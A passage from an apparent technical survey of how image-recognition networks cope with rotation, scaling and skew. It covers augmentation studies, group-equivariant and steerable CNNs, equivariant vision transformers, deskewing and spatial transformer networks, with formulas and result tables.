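Real digits also don't alternate evenly around a ring. To apply the formula, Perin and Deny averaged the similarities so that they depended only on the number of places between two pictures. The formula then worked well for MLPs but less well for CNNs that average their last feature maps. These CNNs made very small errors on the missing rotations, though the theory doesn't guarantee this. Perin and Deny suspect that the CNNs pick up small details that look alike at different angles. Many modern CNNs end with this kind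 of averaging, so the theory may underestimate how well they handle missing rotations.

To test all ten digits, Perin and Deny made further approximations, treating the ten-way choice as a series of two-way comparisons and using only 13 original images of each digit, because the exact calculation becomes very slow with more. The predicted accuracy rose with the number of angles much as a trained MLP's did. The theory therefore explains the trend in small networks for digits, but it explains much less about large networks trained on millions of photographs.

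### Typical and unusual photographs

If networks classify pictures by their similarity to the training pictures, they should be most stable on pictures like those they were trained on. Azulay and Weiss found this pattern in photographs. They marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's photographs of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all were close-ups with the face in the centre. Other categories also had strong biases in the object's size and position. A network can do well on such photographs even if it tolerates only a narrow range of shifts and changes of size.

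To measure how typical a photograph was, they used ResNet50's internal features to find the ten most similar training photographs and averaged the similarity scores. They then moved a crop of the photograph by one pixel. The label almost never changed for the most typical photographs but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Black frames cannot explain the difference, because all the pictures were crops of the kind used in training. Networks with blurred pooling showed the same pattern, and their labels changed for up to 20% of the least typical photographs.

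Networks also tend to be less confident about unusual photographs, and their answer changes more easily when the top two labels are nearly tied. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence about a photograph predicted how stable other networks' labels for it would be, but apparently not as well as the photograph's similarity to the training set did.

Azulay and Weiss tested two kinds of augmentation on CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained one network on photographs shrunk and placed at random positions on a black background, and another on photographs enlarged and cropped. Each network became more stable, but mainly on the kind of picture it had trained on.

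### Common and rare characters

Many scripts have a few very common characters and many rare ones. A network that learned rotation as a general rule from the common characters could apply it to the rare ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested whether networks do this with Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten characters from classical Japanese texts. They reduced the training set so that the most common character had 4,828 examples and the rarest only five, and rotated each example by a random angle.

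Zhou and colleagues then turned test characters to new angles and measured how much the network's probabilities for the 49 labels changed. The probabilities were fairly stable for the common characters but changed much more for the rare ones. The same happened when they varied the background brightness or stroke thickness.

To check whether a network is erratic on rare characters simply because it has seen too few examples to recognise them, Zhou and colleagues gave every class the same number of original characters but included more rotated copies in some classes than in others. Stability still depended on the size of the class, so the variety of angles seems to matter more than the variety of handwriting. This also explains why showing the rare characters more often during training helped only a little, since repeating five pictures doesn't add any new angles.

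Zhou and colleagues got better results by training a second network to imitate the variation in the whole data set and apply it to the rare characters. When the variation was in stroke thickness, this raised average accuracy across the classes from 39.5% to 49.2%. They did not try it for rotation because they knew of no network of this type that had learned to rotate pictures. However, a programmer can rotate the rare characters with ordinary software.

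### Invariance that carries over to new objects

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation, but They Can Learn to Be*, were more optimistic about shifts. They placed small pictures on a canvas 224 pixels wide, trained networks with every picture at the left edge, and tested them with the same pictures all over the canvas. When VGG16 learned handwritten letters this way from scratch, its accuracy across the canvas was about 5%, hardly better than guessing among 26 letters, but it reached 84% if it had first been trained on ImageNet.

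The earlier training didn't need photographs. VGG16 first learned handwritten letters at random positions, then MNIST digits only at the left edge of the canvas. It still recognised 96.8% of digits across the canvas. It had evidently learned something about position that it could apply to new shapes.

But further training could reduce this tolerance. Some networks learned to recognise three-dimensional objects all over the canvas with at least 95% accuracy. After more training on the same objects in one place, their average accuracy across the canvas fell to about 80%.

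In another experiment, Biscione and Bowers trained VGG16 on all the letters at once. The letters A to Y appeared everywhere on the canvas, but Z appeared only in the top right quarter. The network never recognised a Z anywhere else. This is very similar to Perin and Deny's result for rotation.

The order of training may explain why the same network succeeded in one experiment and failed in the other. If Z appears only in the top right, the network can reduce its training error by learning to rule out Z everywhere else. Likewise, in Perin and Deny's experiment, an upright digit is never a 5 during training. But when every letter appears everywhere, position doesn't help predict the label, so the network can learn features that don't depend on position. It can then use these features to recognize a digit it learns later.

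This is compatible with the kernel theory, which assumes that the measure of similarity stays fixed. Earlier training can change that measure so that shifted copies of an object count as nearly identical, which makes the condition for success easy to meet. A direct test for rotation would be to train a network on nine digits at every angle, then teach it the tenth at one angle and test it at the others. The network might do worse than Biscione and Bowers's networks did with shifts, because convolution itself helps with shifts but not with rotation.

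But training order can't be the whole explanation. In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) trained networks to tell apart 50 objects of one kind, such as model aeroplanes. The networks saw some of the objects from every direction and the rest from only a few, all in the same training run. The more objects they saw from every direction, the better they recognised the others in new orientations, even though the total number of pictures stayed the same. This worked only for orientations that amounted to an in-plane rotation of a familiar view. CNNs and a vision transformer behaved alike.

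Cooper and colleagues think this happens because some of the network's units respond to features that several objects share. Aeroplanes all have wings and a tail, so what a network learns about a turned wing on one aeroplane is useful for another. A 5 and a 7 have less in common. There were also 10 to 40 fully seen aeroplanes, compared with nine fully seen digits. But a larger number of objects alone isn't enough, because 25 letters did not help VGG16 to recognise a Z in a new position.

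### Angles outside the trained range

Recognition is harder when no class appears in training at the angles used in the test. In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) trained a small network on MNIST digits turned by up to 72° in steps of 36°, leaving out the nines to avoid confusion with sixes. The network's accuracy was 74% to 79% at the trained angles and 25% to 32% at the others.

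They then added a matrix that acts on the network's internal description of a picture, and trained it to have the same effect as turning the picture by one step. Applying the matrix repeatedly imitates larger turns, including ones that never occurred in training. For a new digit, the network tries every number of steps and keeps the result closest to a stored set of descriptions of upright digits. Accuracy was 85% to 89% at all ten angles. However, training required data on how far each digit was turned. Nobody has yet shown that methods of this kind work outside the trained range on large sets of photographs.

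The form of the input can matter as much as the training. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, gave a small transformer lists of points in three-dimensional space instead of pixels. It needed relatively few transformed copies of each object to learn to tolerate rotation, shifts or changes of size, including larger ones than those in training. It needed far more copies for general affine maps, which include skew, and was still less accurate on them.

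Part of the reason is that attention compares two points by multiplying their coordinates. In the simplest case, the result depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them. Skew changes both the distances and the angle, while rotating the whole object changes neither. A vision transformer lacks this advantage because it receives brightness values in fixed patches, not the coordinates of the strokes.

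### Large pretrained models

Large image encoders, the networks that produce embeddings, have trained on far more varied pictures than those in MNIST or ImageNet. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) compared the features that four of these encoders (CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B) produce for upright and rotated characters. The characters came from Omniglot, handwritten English and Times New Roman.

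In all four encoders, the features stayed similar for tilts of up to 30° and became less similar beyond that. Features from SigLIP and the Qwen encoder changed less than those from DINOv2, which changed most on Times New Roman. Printed English is very common online, so familiarity with a character evidently does not ensure tolerance of rotation, possibly because printed text is nearly always upright and even a huge training set may contain few examples at steep angles.

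Photographs are usually upright too. In *What DINO saw*, flipping photographs top to bottom reduced the overlap between the marked and correct regions from 0.762 to 0.476, nearly as much as a quarter turn did. A flip doesn't blur or crop the picture, so that kind of damage can't be the cause. However, the program that marked the objects was trained on unflipped photographs, so some of the loss may come from that program rather than from DINOv2.

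An encoder's features may record both what a character is and how far it is turned, so a change in them is not necessarily a fault. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tests successive layers of CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and standard vision transformers on mental rotation tasks. For tasks with text, the earlier layers of all the models contained useful information, but only CLIP and DINOv3 preserved it in their final layers. A program that uses only an encoder's final output may therefore miss information about rotated text that earlier layers contain.

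## Networks with rotation built in, tested on rotated digits

Perin and Deny argue that conventional networks can't learn rotation as a general rule. A designer can instead build rotation into the architecture, as convolution already does for shifts. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, extended convolution to handle quarter turns. On rotated MNIST digits, their network made fewer than half as many errors as an ordinary CNN with about the same number of weights.

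### Groups and group convolution

A group is a set of transformations that contains the result of doing any two of them in sequence and, for each transformation, one that undoes it. Rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group, but rotations of up to 30° in either direction do not, because two turns of 20° make 40°. Cohen and Welling used the group p4, which combines the four rotations with all shifts by whole pixels.

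Group convolution turns each filter as well as moving it across the picture. If f is the picture and ψ the filter, the response for a transformation g is

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σᵤ f(u)·ψ(g⁻¹u)

where the sum runs over all pixels u. The transformation g specifies the filter's position and orientation, and g⁻¹ undoes it. To find the weight that the moved filter has at pixel u, the program moves u back and looks up the weight in the original filter.

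A short calculation shows that this is equivariant. Turning the picture by r replaces f(u) with f(r⁻¹u). If v stands for r⁻¹u, then

Σᵤ f(r⁻¹u)·ψ(g⁻¹u) = Σᵥ f(v)·ψ(g⁻¹rv) = [f ⋆ ψ](r⁻¹g)

Every response to the turned picture is therefore a response to the original picture, stored under a different g. But the substitution works only if r⁻¹ sends every pixel exactly onto a pixel, which is true for a quarter turn but not for a 45° turn.

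### One edge filter in four orientations

In this example, a patch has 3 by 3 pixels, with ink as 1 and paper as 0. A filter with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right responds to an edge with ink on its right. Quarter turns of the filter give three more versions, for ink above, on the left and below. The table shows the responses of all four to an edge through the centre of the patch. Each pixel that the edge cuts in half has the value ½.

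| Edge | Ink on right | Ink above | Ink on left | Ink below | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, ink on the right | 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Turned 90° anticlockwise | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| Turned 45° anticlockwise | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

The quarter turn moves each response one place along the row. In a full picture, each version of the filter produces a map of responses, and the quarter turn also rotates these maps, so a response at the top right moves to the top left. The largest response over all orientations and positions is still 3, so a network that uses only this maximum gives the same output.

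At 45°, the edge falls between two of the filters. The four outputs become 2, 2, −2 and −2, which is not a reordering of 3, 0, −3 and 0, and the maximum drops by a third. The network still has to learn from examples how digits look at angles between 0° and 90°, but what it learns there applies automatically to the other three quarters of the circle.

Later layers receive maps that have an orientation as well as a position, so their filters have separate weights for each orientation. For example, a filter that responds to an upright stroke meeting a horizontal one at its top responds equally to the same corner in all four orientations. Applying ReLU to each value separately preserves this equal response.

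### The rotated MNIST benchmark

Larochelle and co-workers introduced Rotated MNIST, a set of 62,000 digits, in 2007. Each digit is rotated by a random angle from the full circle (*Co-Attentive Equivariant Neural Networks*, 2019). Cohen and Welling trained on 10,000 of them, used 2,000 to choose the design and tested on 50,000. That leaves about 1,000 training examples of each digit, or fewer than three per degree. Because the training digits cover every angle, the benchmark measures how efficiently a network learns about rotation, not whether it can read digits at angles missing from its training.

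The ordinary CNN had seven layers with 20 channels each. Cohen and Welling replaced every convolution with a group convolution and halved the channels to 10 per layer, which kept the number of weights about the same. They also tested a version that took the maximum over the four orientations after every layer instead of only at the end.

| Network | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 5.03% |
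| Group convolution, maximum after every layer | 3.21% |
| Group convolution, maximum at the end | 2.28% |

The best earlier result was 3.98%. Taking the maximum early does worse because it discards the direction of each stroke, so the next layer can detect two strokes close together but not whether they are parallel or at right angles. This disadvantage may depend on the design, however. Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, repeated the comparison with 16 orientations and found error rates of 0.90% and 0.82%. Taking the maximum early reduces the number of weights each channel needs, so their early-maximum network could have many more channels.

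Group convolution also helped with the CIFAR-10 photographs, although most objects in them are upright. Cohen and Welling reduced the error rate of a 44-layer ResNet from 9.45% to 6.46% by building in quarter turns and reflections. When the training set included mirrored and shifted copies, the improvement was smaller, from 5.61% to 4.94%. Edges and corners occur in many directions even in an upright photograph, so it makes sense for the early layers to treat all directions alike.

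### Steerable filters and finer angles

Turning a filter by 30° moves its weights to points between the pixels, just as turning a picture does. Steerable filters avoid interpolation by combining patterns that have a simple formula for rotation. Let φ be a pixel's direction from the centre of the filter. A pattern that varies as cos(mφ), where m is a whole number, completes m cycles around the centre. Turning it by an angle θ gives

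cos(m(φ − θ)) = cos(mθ)·cos(mφ) + sin(mθ)·sin(mφ)

The rotated pattern is a weighted sum of a fixed cosine pattern and a fixed sine pattern. A program can compute these two patterns once, then produce the rotated pattern at any angle by changing the two weights.

The edge filter in the example is of this kind, with m = 1, because each weight equals the pixel's horizontal distance from the centre. The filter for ink above is its sine partner. Both respond to the 45° edge with 2, so the filter turned by 45° would respond with 2 × cos 45° + 2 × sin 45°, or about 2.83, which is much closer to the original 3. The rest of the difference comes from the square patch and the coarse pixels.

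Weiler and Cesa used steerable filters to build networks with up to 20 orientations. They kept the number of weights roughly constant and trained on 12,000 digits. For the rotated digits, they also trained every network, including the ordinary CNN, on randomly rotated copies.

| Network | Error on rotated digits | Error on upright digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 2.87% | 0.91% |
| 2 orientations | 1.32% | 0.87% |
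| 4 orientations | 1.02% | 0.99% |
| 8 orientations | 0.84% | 0.89% |
| 12 orientations | 0.80% | 0.89% |
| 16 orientations | 0.82% | 0.95% |

Built-in rotation therefore helped a great deal even when the ordinary network was trained with augmentation. Most of the improvement came from the first four orientations, and going beyond 8 to 12 didn't help further. This may be because, with four orientations, an edge can be up to 45° from the nearest edge filter, which then responds at about 71% of full strength (cos 45°). With 12 orientations, an edge is at most 15° from the nearest filter, which still responds at about 97%.

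Weiler and Cesa also tried networks that treat the angle as continuous. The best of these had an error rate of 1.01% on rotated digits, worse than the network with eight separate orientations. One likely reason is that a continuous design limits which nonlinear functions a network can use. In many of the continuous networks, these functions could change the length of a group of responses but not its direction.

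Weiler and Cesa point out that on a square grid of pixels, only quarter turns and reflections are exact. *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2025) describes a network with eight orientations as exactly equivariant to turns of 45°, which is true only for an ideal continuous picture. Patterns with many cycles also cause aliasing near the centre of a filter, where there are too few pixels to represent them, so Weiler and Cesa's software leaves these patterns out.

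### Changes of size

Rotating a digit by 30° twelve times returns it to its original orientation, but repeatedly enlarging or skewing it never brings it back. Enlarging a digit by 20% twelve times makes it almost nine times as large, and twelve skews of 0.3 add up to a skew of 3.6. The designer therefore has to choose a limit on the sizes and slants that the network should cover.

In *Scale-Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Sosnovik, Szmaja and Smeulders (2019) apply each filter at several sizes, using four in their tests on digits. When a digit grows by one step, each response moves to the next larger size, much as a quarter turn moves responses between orientations. But the response at the largest size has no larger size to move to, and the smallest size receives a new response. They calculate the filters at each size from smooth formulas, so the network need not resize pictures by interpolation.

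The result is still only approximately equivariant. Sosnovik and colleagues compared resizing a photograph before filtering it with resizing it afterwards. The difference was not much more than 6% even after 50 layers, but it grew when they shrank the photograph by a factor of more than 16.

They then shrank MNIST digits to random sizes between 30% and 100%, so the smallest were about six pixels high. They trained on 10,000 of these and tested on 50,000. In some tests they enlarged the whole picture from 28 to 56 pixels across before giving it to the network.

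| Network and picture size | Error without augmentation | Error with resized copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN, 28 pixels | 2.56% | 1.96% |
| Scale-equivariant, 28 pixels | 2.08% | 1.76% |
| Ordinary CNN, 56 pixels | 2.02% | 1.60% |
| Scale-equivariant, 56 pixels | 1.68% | 1.42% |

The gains are much smaller than those for rotation. Augmentation alone helped the ordinary CNN more than the scale-equivariant design did, and enlarging the pictures helped slightly more than the design did. Combining all three worked best. Augmentation may be less reliable when several objects change size independently. *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (2025) found that training on such pictures helped but didn't guarantee equivariance.

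The limit on sizes can reduce accuracy if filters combine responses from neighbouring sizes, because the smallest and largest sizes lack neighbours on one side. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, a network with such filters had an error rate of 14.08%, compared with 11.48% for an ordinary network. Sosnovik and colleagues attribute the higher error rate to the missing sizes. Another version, which kept the sizes separate and took the maximum over them at several points in the network, had an error rate of 8.51%. *Just a Matter of Scale?* (2022) likewise compared four networks and found that those closer to exact scale equivariance were generally more accurate.

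### Skew and general affine maps

Rotation and skew preserve the area of a digit, but scaling does not. If a digit doubles in width and height, it covers four times as many pixels, so a filter enlarged to match would respond four times as strongly. MacDonald, Ramasinghe and Lucey (2021), in *Enabling Equivariance for Arbitrary Lie Groups*, prove that the group convolution formula therefore fails for any transformation that changes areas. They correct it by dividing each response by the factor by which the transformation changes area, which is four in this example.

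The number of combinations is a bigger problem. Twelve angles, five sizes and five skews would require 300 versions of each filter at every position. MacDonald and colleagues therefore use a random sample of affine maps. These maps are hard to sample evenly because their range is unlimited. Mironenco and Forré (2023) make this easier in *Lie Group Decompositions for Equivariant Neural Networks* by splitting each map into a rotation and a stretch, which they sample separately. Such a network is equivariant only on average over many samples, and any one sample leaves some error.

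The standard test for these networks is affNIST, a set of MNIST digits altered by affine transformations. The networks train only on unaltered MNIST digits, so the test, unlike rotated MNIST, measures tolerance of changes missing from the training set. MacDonald and colleagues cite an accuracy of 66% for an ordinary CNN and 79% for an early capsule network, a design in which groups of units are meant to represent both a feature and its pose. They report that their own network improved on ordinary CNNs by about 30% and beat every capsule network except one, which reached 97.69%. Mironenco and Forré report that their network did better than earlier proposals on the same task.

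The best capsule network's success is surprising because nothing in its mathematics guarantees that it will tolerate affine changes. MacDonald and colleagues say nobody yet understands how these networks do so well. A network evidently doesn't need exact equivariance to read moderately distorted digits.

### Computation and excess symmetry

Cohen and Welling's network had about as many weights as the ordinary CNN but needed about four times as many multiplications. Its 10 channels in four orientations produced 40 maps per layer, so each layer connected 40 input maps to 40 output maps. That makes 1,600 pairs, compared with 400 for the ordinary CNN's 20 maps. If the number of weights stays fixed, the multiplications increase in proportion to the number of orientations.

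*Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) reduces the number of weights by using the same flat filter for all the orientations in a layer's input. With a similar total number of weights, its network made significantly fewer errors on rotated MNIST than Cohen and Welling's. For changes of size, training time depends mainly on whether the network resizes pictures during training. On the 56-pixel digits, one pass through the training set took 3.8 seconds for an ordinary CNN, 6.8 seconds for the most accurate of Sosnovik and colleagues' networks, and 46 seconds for a method that resized pictures.

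Too much symmetry can also make a network less accurate. When Weiler and Cesa added reflections to their 16-orientation network, its error rate on rotated digits rose from 0.82% to 1.65%. The modified network treats a digit and its mirror image as the same, and a reflected 4 turned by 90° can look like a 7. Full rotation invariance also slightly reduced accuracy on upright digits, where it makes a network confuse 6 with 9 for no benefit.

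Weiler and Cesa's remedy is to limit the symmetry to the early layers, because small strokes and corners occur in every direction even though whole digits do not. On upright digits, a network with 16 rotations and reflections in its first five layers, and no rotation or reflection symmetry after that, had an error rate of 0.68%. The error rate was 1.68% with the same symmetry throughout and 0.82% with none. On rotated digits, the best version kept the rotations but dropped reflections after the third layer, with an error rate of 0.77%.

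This suits handwriting better than full invariance does, but it doesn't give a network tolerance of exactly 30° in either direction, because those rotations don't form a group. Other designs therefore enforce the symmetry only approximately. *A Probabilistic Approach to Learning the Degree of Equivariance in Steerable CNNs* (2024) describes a network that learns during training how much symmetry to keep in each layer. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) measures how far a network departs from exact symmetry and divides the result by the size of the weights and of the input, so that a layer doesn't appear more equivariant merely because its weights are small.

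### Equivariant vision transformers

Building rotation into a vision transformer is harder than building it into a CNN because a quarter turn changes both the order of the patches and their contents. In *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer*, Fu, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply each patch filter in four orientations, or in eight with reflections. Later layers share weights between orientations, as a group convolution does. Patches that a quarter turn swaps receive the same position code, so the four corner patches share one. Together, these changes make the network exactly equivariant to quarter turns.

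They tested several networks on ImageNet, including Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows.

| Network | Ordinary version | With quarter turns and reflections |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 74.28% (6 million weights) | 74.57% (7 million) |
| ViT-S | 78.23% (22 million) | 78.69% (17 million) |
| ViT-B | 77.18% (87 million) | 80.28% (38 million) |
| Swin-T | 80.99% (28 million) | 81.10% (31 million) |

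Part of ViT-B's 3.1-point gain may come from having fewer weights to train. The ordinary ViT-B was less accurate than the much smaller ViT-S, which suggests that its training didn't suit its size. Fu and colleagues also list DeiT-B, a similar network of almost the same size with different training, at 81.80%. The smaller networks gained less than half a point. Swin-T did better with rotations alone, at 82.07%, which is another sign that adding reflections can reduce accuracy.

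These figures are for photographs in their usual orientation. The equivariant networks would do equally well on photographs turned by 90°, but their design does not guarantee this for a turn of 30°.

Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, tested a more natural use of the idea, classifying aerial photographs. These have no right way up, so turning one shouldn't change its label. The photographs came from PatternNet, a set of 30,400 images in 38 categories such as beaches and runways. The networks had eight symmetries on a grid of square patches and twelve on a grid of hexagonal patches, which allows turns of 60°.

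With 10% of the training set, or 64 photographs per category, the ordinary transformer did significantly worse than the equivariant ones. With the full training set of 640 per category, they all did about equally well, though one of the equivariant networks may have been slightly worse. Even with scarce data, more symmetry did not always help, since a hexagonal network with six symmetries was slightly more accurate than one with twelve.

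A network with eight symmetries learns as much from one labelled photograph as an ordinary network learns from eight turned and reflected copies. This advantage matters less when there are already plenty of examples in many orientations. Ông and Bökman also prove that adding symmetry to a fixed design can only reduce the range of functions the network can compute. All their networks had at most 500,000 weights, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

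An equivariant network isn't always much more accurate when training data is scarce. Fu and colleagues also trained Swin-T on only 50,000 photographs, and building in symmetry raised its accuracy from 87.06% to just 87.08%, though the equivariant version had half as many weights.

### Built-in symmetry with more data and computing power

If augmentation can teach a symmetry, a designer with enough data might do better to use a simpler network. Some prominent systems do this, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Its network has no built-in rotation and was trained on rotated copies, even though a molecule's structure doesn't depend on its orientation.

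Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) tested this systematically in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* by comparing a standard transformer with an equivariant one. The task was a physics problem that did not involve images. Each model received the positions of several colliding objects at two moments and had to predict where they would be next. When the scene is rotated, shifted or reflected, the correct answer changes in the same way.

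The first experiment fixed the amount of computation and varied the amount of training data. With little data, the equivariant transformer was far better than the standard one. But augmentation closed this gap when the standard transformer trained on the same examples thousands of times, each time in a new orientation. This supports the view that augmentation can replace built-in symmetry, given enough training time.

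In the second experiment, data was practically unlimited and they varied the computation C, measured in arithmetic operations, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹. The best achievable error closely followed these formulas:

standard: 1.03 / C^0.268
equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236

Over this range, the equivariant transformer's error was about half the standard one's. Augmentation could not close this gap, because each example was already new. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that the equivariant transformer learns faster because it searches only among functions that respect the symmetry.

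The formulas give a ratio of about 2.3 at the smallest budget and 1.8 at the largest. If this trend continued, the two transformers would perform equally well with a budget of around 10²⁷ operations, roughly 100 times the figure Brehmer and colleagues give for the largest language models of 2024. But the exponents are uncertain enough that the gap might never close, or might widen.

A count of operations also doesn't measure how efficiently the hardware carries them out. According to the first formula, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. But Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same operation count could differ by up to a factor of ten in training time, and that their equivariant software used the processors less efficiently. In practice, much of the equivariant model's advantage could therefore disappear until someone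 writes faster software.

Ông and Bökman cite an argument from earlier work by Bökman and others that symmetry can instead save computation in large networks. In a layer with 100 features and mirror symmetry, the designer can arrange for 50 features to stay the same when the picture is reflected and 50 to change sign. An equivariant linear layer never mixes the two kinds, so it needs two blocks of 50 × 50 multiplications, or 5,000 in total, instead of 10,000. Larger groups divide the features into more blocks and save more. Cohen and Welling's network needed four times the computation because they kept the number of weights fixed and doubled the number of maps, whereas this argument keeps the number of features fixed and reduces the weights. Ông and Bökman saw no such saving in their own small networks.

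## Networks that straighten the image before reading it

A program can estimate the transformation in a picture, undo it, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier with no built-in handling of rotation. Researchers call this canonicalisation because it brings every picture to one standard, or canonical, pose.

Let h(x) be the transformation that the program estimates for picture x. The classifier then receives h(x)⁻¹x. Suppose someone applies a further transformation T, and the estimate changes to match, so that h(Tx) = T·h(x). The classifier now receives

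(T·h(x))⁻¹·T·x = h(x)⁻¹·T⁻¹·T·x = h(x)⁻¹·x

which is the same picture as before. Any classifier becomes invariant to T in this way, whatever its design. The estimate has to be consistent, but it does not have to be correct. If the program leaves every 7 leaning by 10°, a classifier trained on its output can still learn to read sevens.

### Deskewing digits

The oldest method of this kind, deskewing, needs no training. It estimates the slant of a digit from image moments, which are averages of the ink's position and spread:

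slant = cov(x, y) / var(y)

The covariance is the average of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) over all the ink, where x̄ and ȳ are the mean position, and the variance is the average of (y − ȳ)². The program then slides each row sideways, replacing x with x − slant·(y − ȳ).

Suppose there is ink at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4). The mean position is (1, 2), the covariance of x and y is (2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 4/3, and the variance of y is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3, so the slant is (4/3)/(8/3) = 0.5. The bottom point moves right by 0.5 × 2 = 1, the top point moves left by 1, and the middle point does not move. All three points then lie on the vertical line x = 1.

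Skewing a digit by a further k adds exactly k to its estimated slant, so deskewing can remove any amount of skew, although interpolation blurs the image and any ink that leaves the frame is lost. Deskewing removes only part of a rotation. Rotating a 4 by 30° tilts both its stem and its crossbar. Sliding the rows until the stem is upright leaves the crossbar sloping by about 23°.

Deskewing helped simple classifiers a great deal on MNIST. LeCun and colleagues reported that it halved the error rate of the nearest-neighbour method, and cut that of a linear classifier from 12.0% to 8.4% and that of a small two-layer network from 4.7% to 1.6%. Training the same network on distorted copies reduced its error rate only to 3.6%. Stronger classifiers may have little to gain from deskewing. LeNet-5 reached an error rate of 0.95% without deskewing or distorted copies, and a 2002 support vector machine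 trained on copies shifted by one pixel had an error rate of 0.68% with or without deskewing.

### Spatial transformers

Moments work for a single digit on a blank page, but they fail if there is other ink in the picture. Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, replaced the fixed formula with a small network that learns to estimate the transformation. It looks at the picture and outputs six numbers, which define an affine map. The program lays a regular grid over the picture it is about to produce, and the map gives the point (x, y) of the original from which each grid position (x′, y′) takes its value:

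x = θ₁·x′ + θ₂·y′ + θ₃
y = θ₄·x′ + θ₅·y′ + θ₆

Bilinear interpolation gives the grey level at that point. To straighten a digit with a skew of 0.3, the six numbers should be 1, 0.3, 0 and 0, 1, 0. These numbers also describe the skew itself, because the map gives the point to read in the skewed image, where the top of the digit lies to the right.

The small network trains together with the classifier, using only the digits' labels, without being given the correct values for the six numbers. This works because the interpolated grey levels change smoothly with those numbers. In the earlier example, a point three quarters of the way between columns that average 4 and 8 had a grey level of 7. Moving the point a tenth of a pixel to the right raises the level to 7.4. Software can therefore calculate how a slight change in each of the six numbers would alter the loss, and adjust them accordingly.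 The numbers start at 1, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, which leave the picture unchanged.

Jaderberg and colleagues trained and tested networks on MNIST digits distorted in several ways. The table gives error rates for an MLP and a CNN, each with and without an affine spatial transformer. Each network had about 400,000 weights, including any in the transformer.

| Distortion | MLP | MLP with transformer | CNN | CNN with transformer |
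|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation up to 90° either way | 2.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Rotation up to 45°, resizing and shifts | 5.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Perspective distortion | 3.1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Elastic distortion | 3.2% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

With the transformer, the MLP did as well as the CNN on the first three distortions, although an MLP has no convolution or pooling. The transformer helped least with elastic distortion, which no affine map can undo. When the digits were at random positions among fragments of other digits, the transformer cut the CNN's error rate from 3.5% to 1.7%.

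All the networks were trained on the distortions in the test, so the results show that straightening makes better use of a given number of weights, but not how well it works at unfamiliar angles. The transformers learned to turn digits to the average pose in the training set, which was upright.

On photographed house numbers, the transformer helped most when the picture included a lot of background. It could zoom in on the digits, which reduced the share of house numbers that the network misread from 4.0% to 3.6% for tightly cropped photographs and from 5.6% to 3.9% for loosely cropped ones.

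One transformer applies one map to the whole picture, so it can't properly straighten several characters with different poses. Jaderberg and colleagues tested this by training networks to add two digits that had been rotated, resized and shifted independently. An MLP with one transformer gave the wrong sum 18.5% of the time, compared with 14.7% for an ordinary CNN. With two transformers, the MLP's error rate fell to 5.8%, because each transformer learned to straighten one digit. A handwritten word whose letters lean by different amounts would presumably cause the same problem.

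### Why straightening feature maps fails

Jaderberg and colleagues suggested that designers could place a transformer at any depth in a network, where it would warp feature maps instead of the picture. This is attractive because deeper layers contain better information about a digit's pose. But Finnveden, Jansson and Lindeberg point out in *Understanding when spatial transformer networks do not support invariance* (2020) that warping a feature map does not undo the transformation of the picture.

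A network may have one feature map that responds to the letter W and another that responds to M. If the input is an upside-down W, the M map responds. Turning both maps by 180° moves that response to the right place but leaves it in the M map, so the later layers receive an M. Group convolution avoids this because it moves responses between orientations as well as between positions.

*Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (Jansson, Maydanskiy and colleagues, 2020) proves that transforming a network's feature maps cannot, in general, make recognition invariant to pose, even with a perfect estimate of the pose. Shifts are an exception, because convolution is equivariant to them. Rotation is another if the features do not depend on orientation, but such features can't distinguish an upright stroke from a horizontal one. Skew and scaling change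 the region that a filter would have to cover, so they affect every useful filter of limited size.

Finnveden and colleagues used MNIST digits to compare a network that warps the picture with one that warps the feature maps after the first layer. They also built a third version, which estimates the pose from the classifier's first layer but warps the original picture.

| Network | Spread of angles after correction | Error, rotated digits | Error, resized digits | Error, shifted digits |
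|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | – | 1.71% | 1.38% | 1.61% |
| Warps feature maps | 47° | 1.32% | 0.96% | 1.16% |
| Warps the picture | 23° | 1.08% | 0.85% | 1.10% |
| Warps the picture, shared first layer | 19° | 0.98% | 0.82% | 1.13% |

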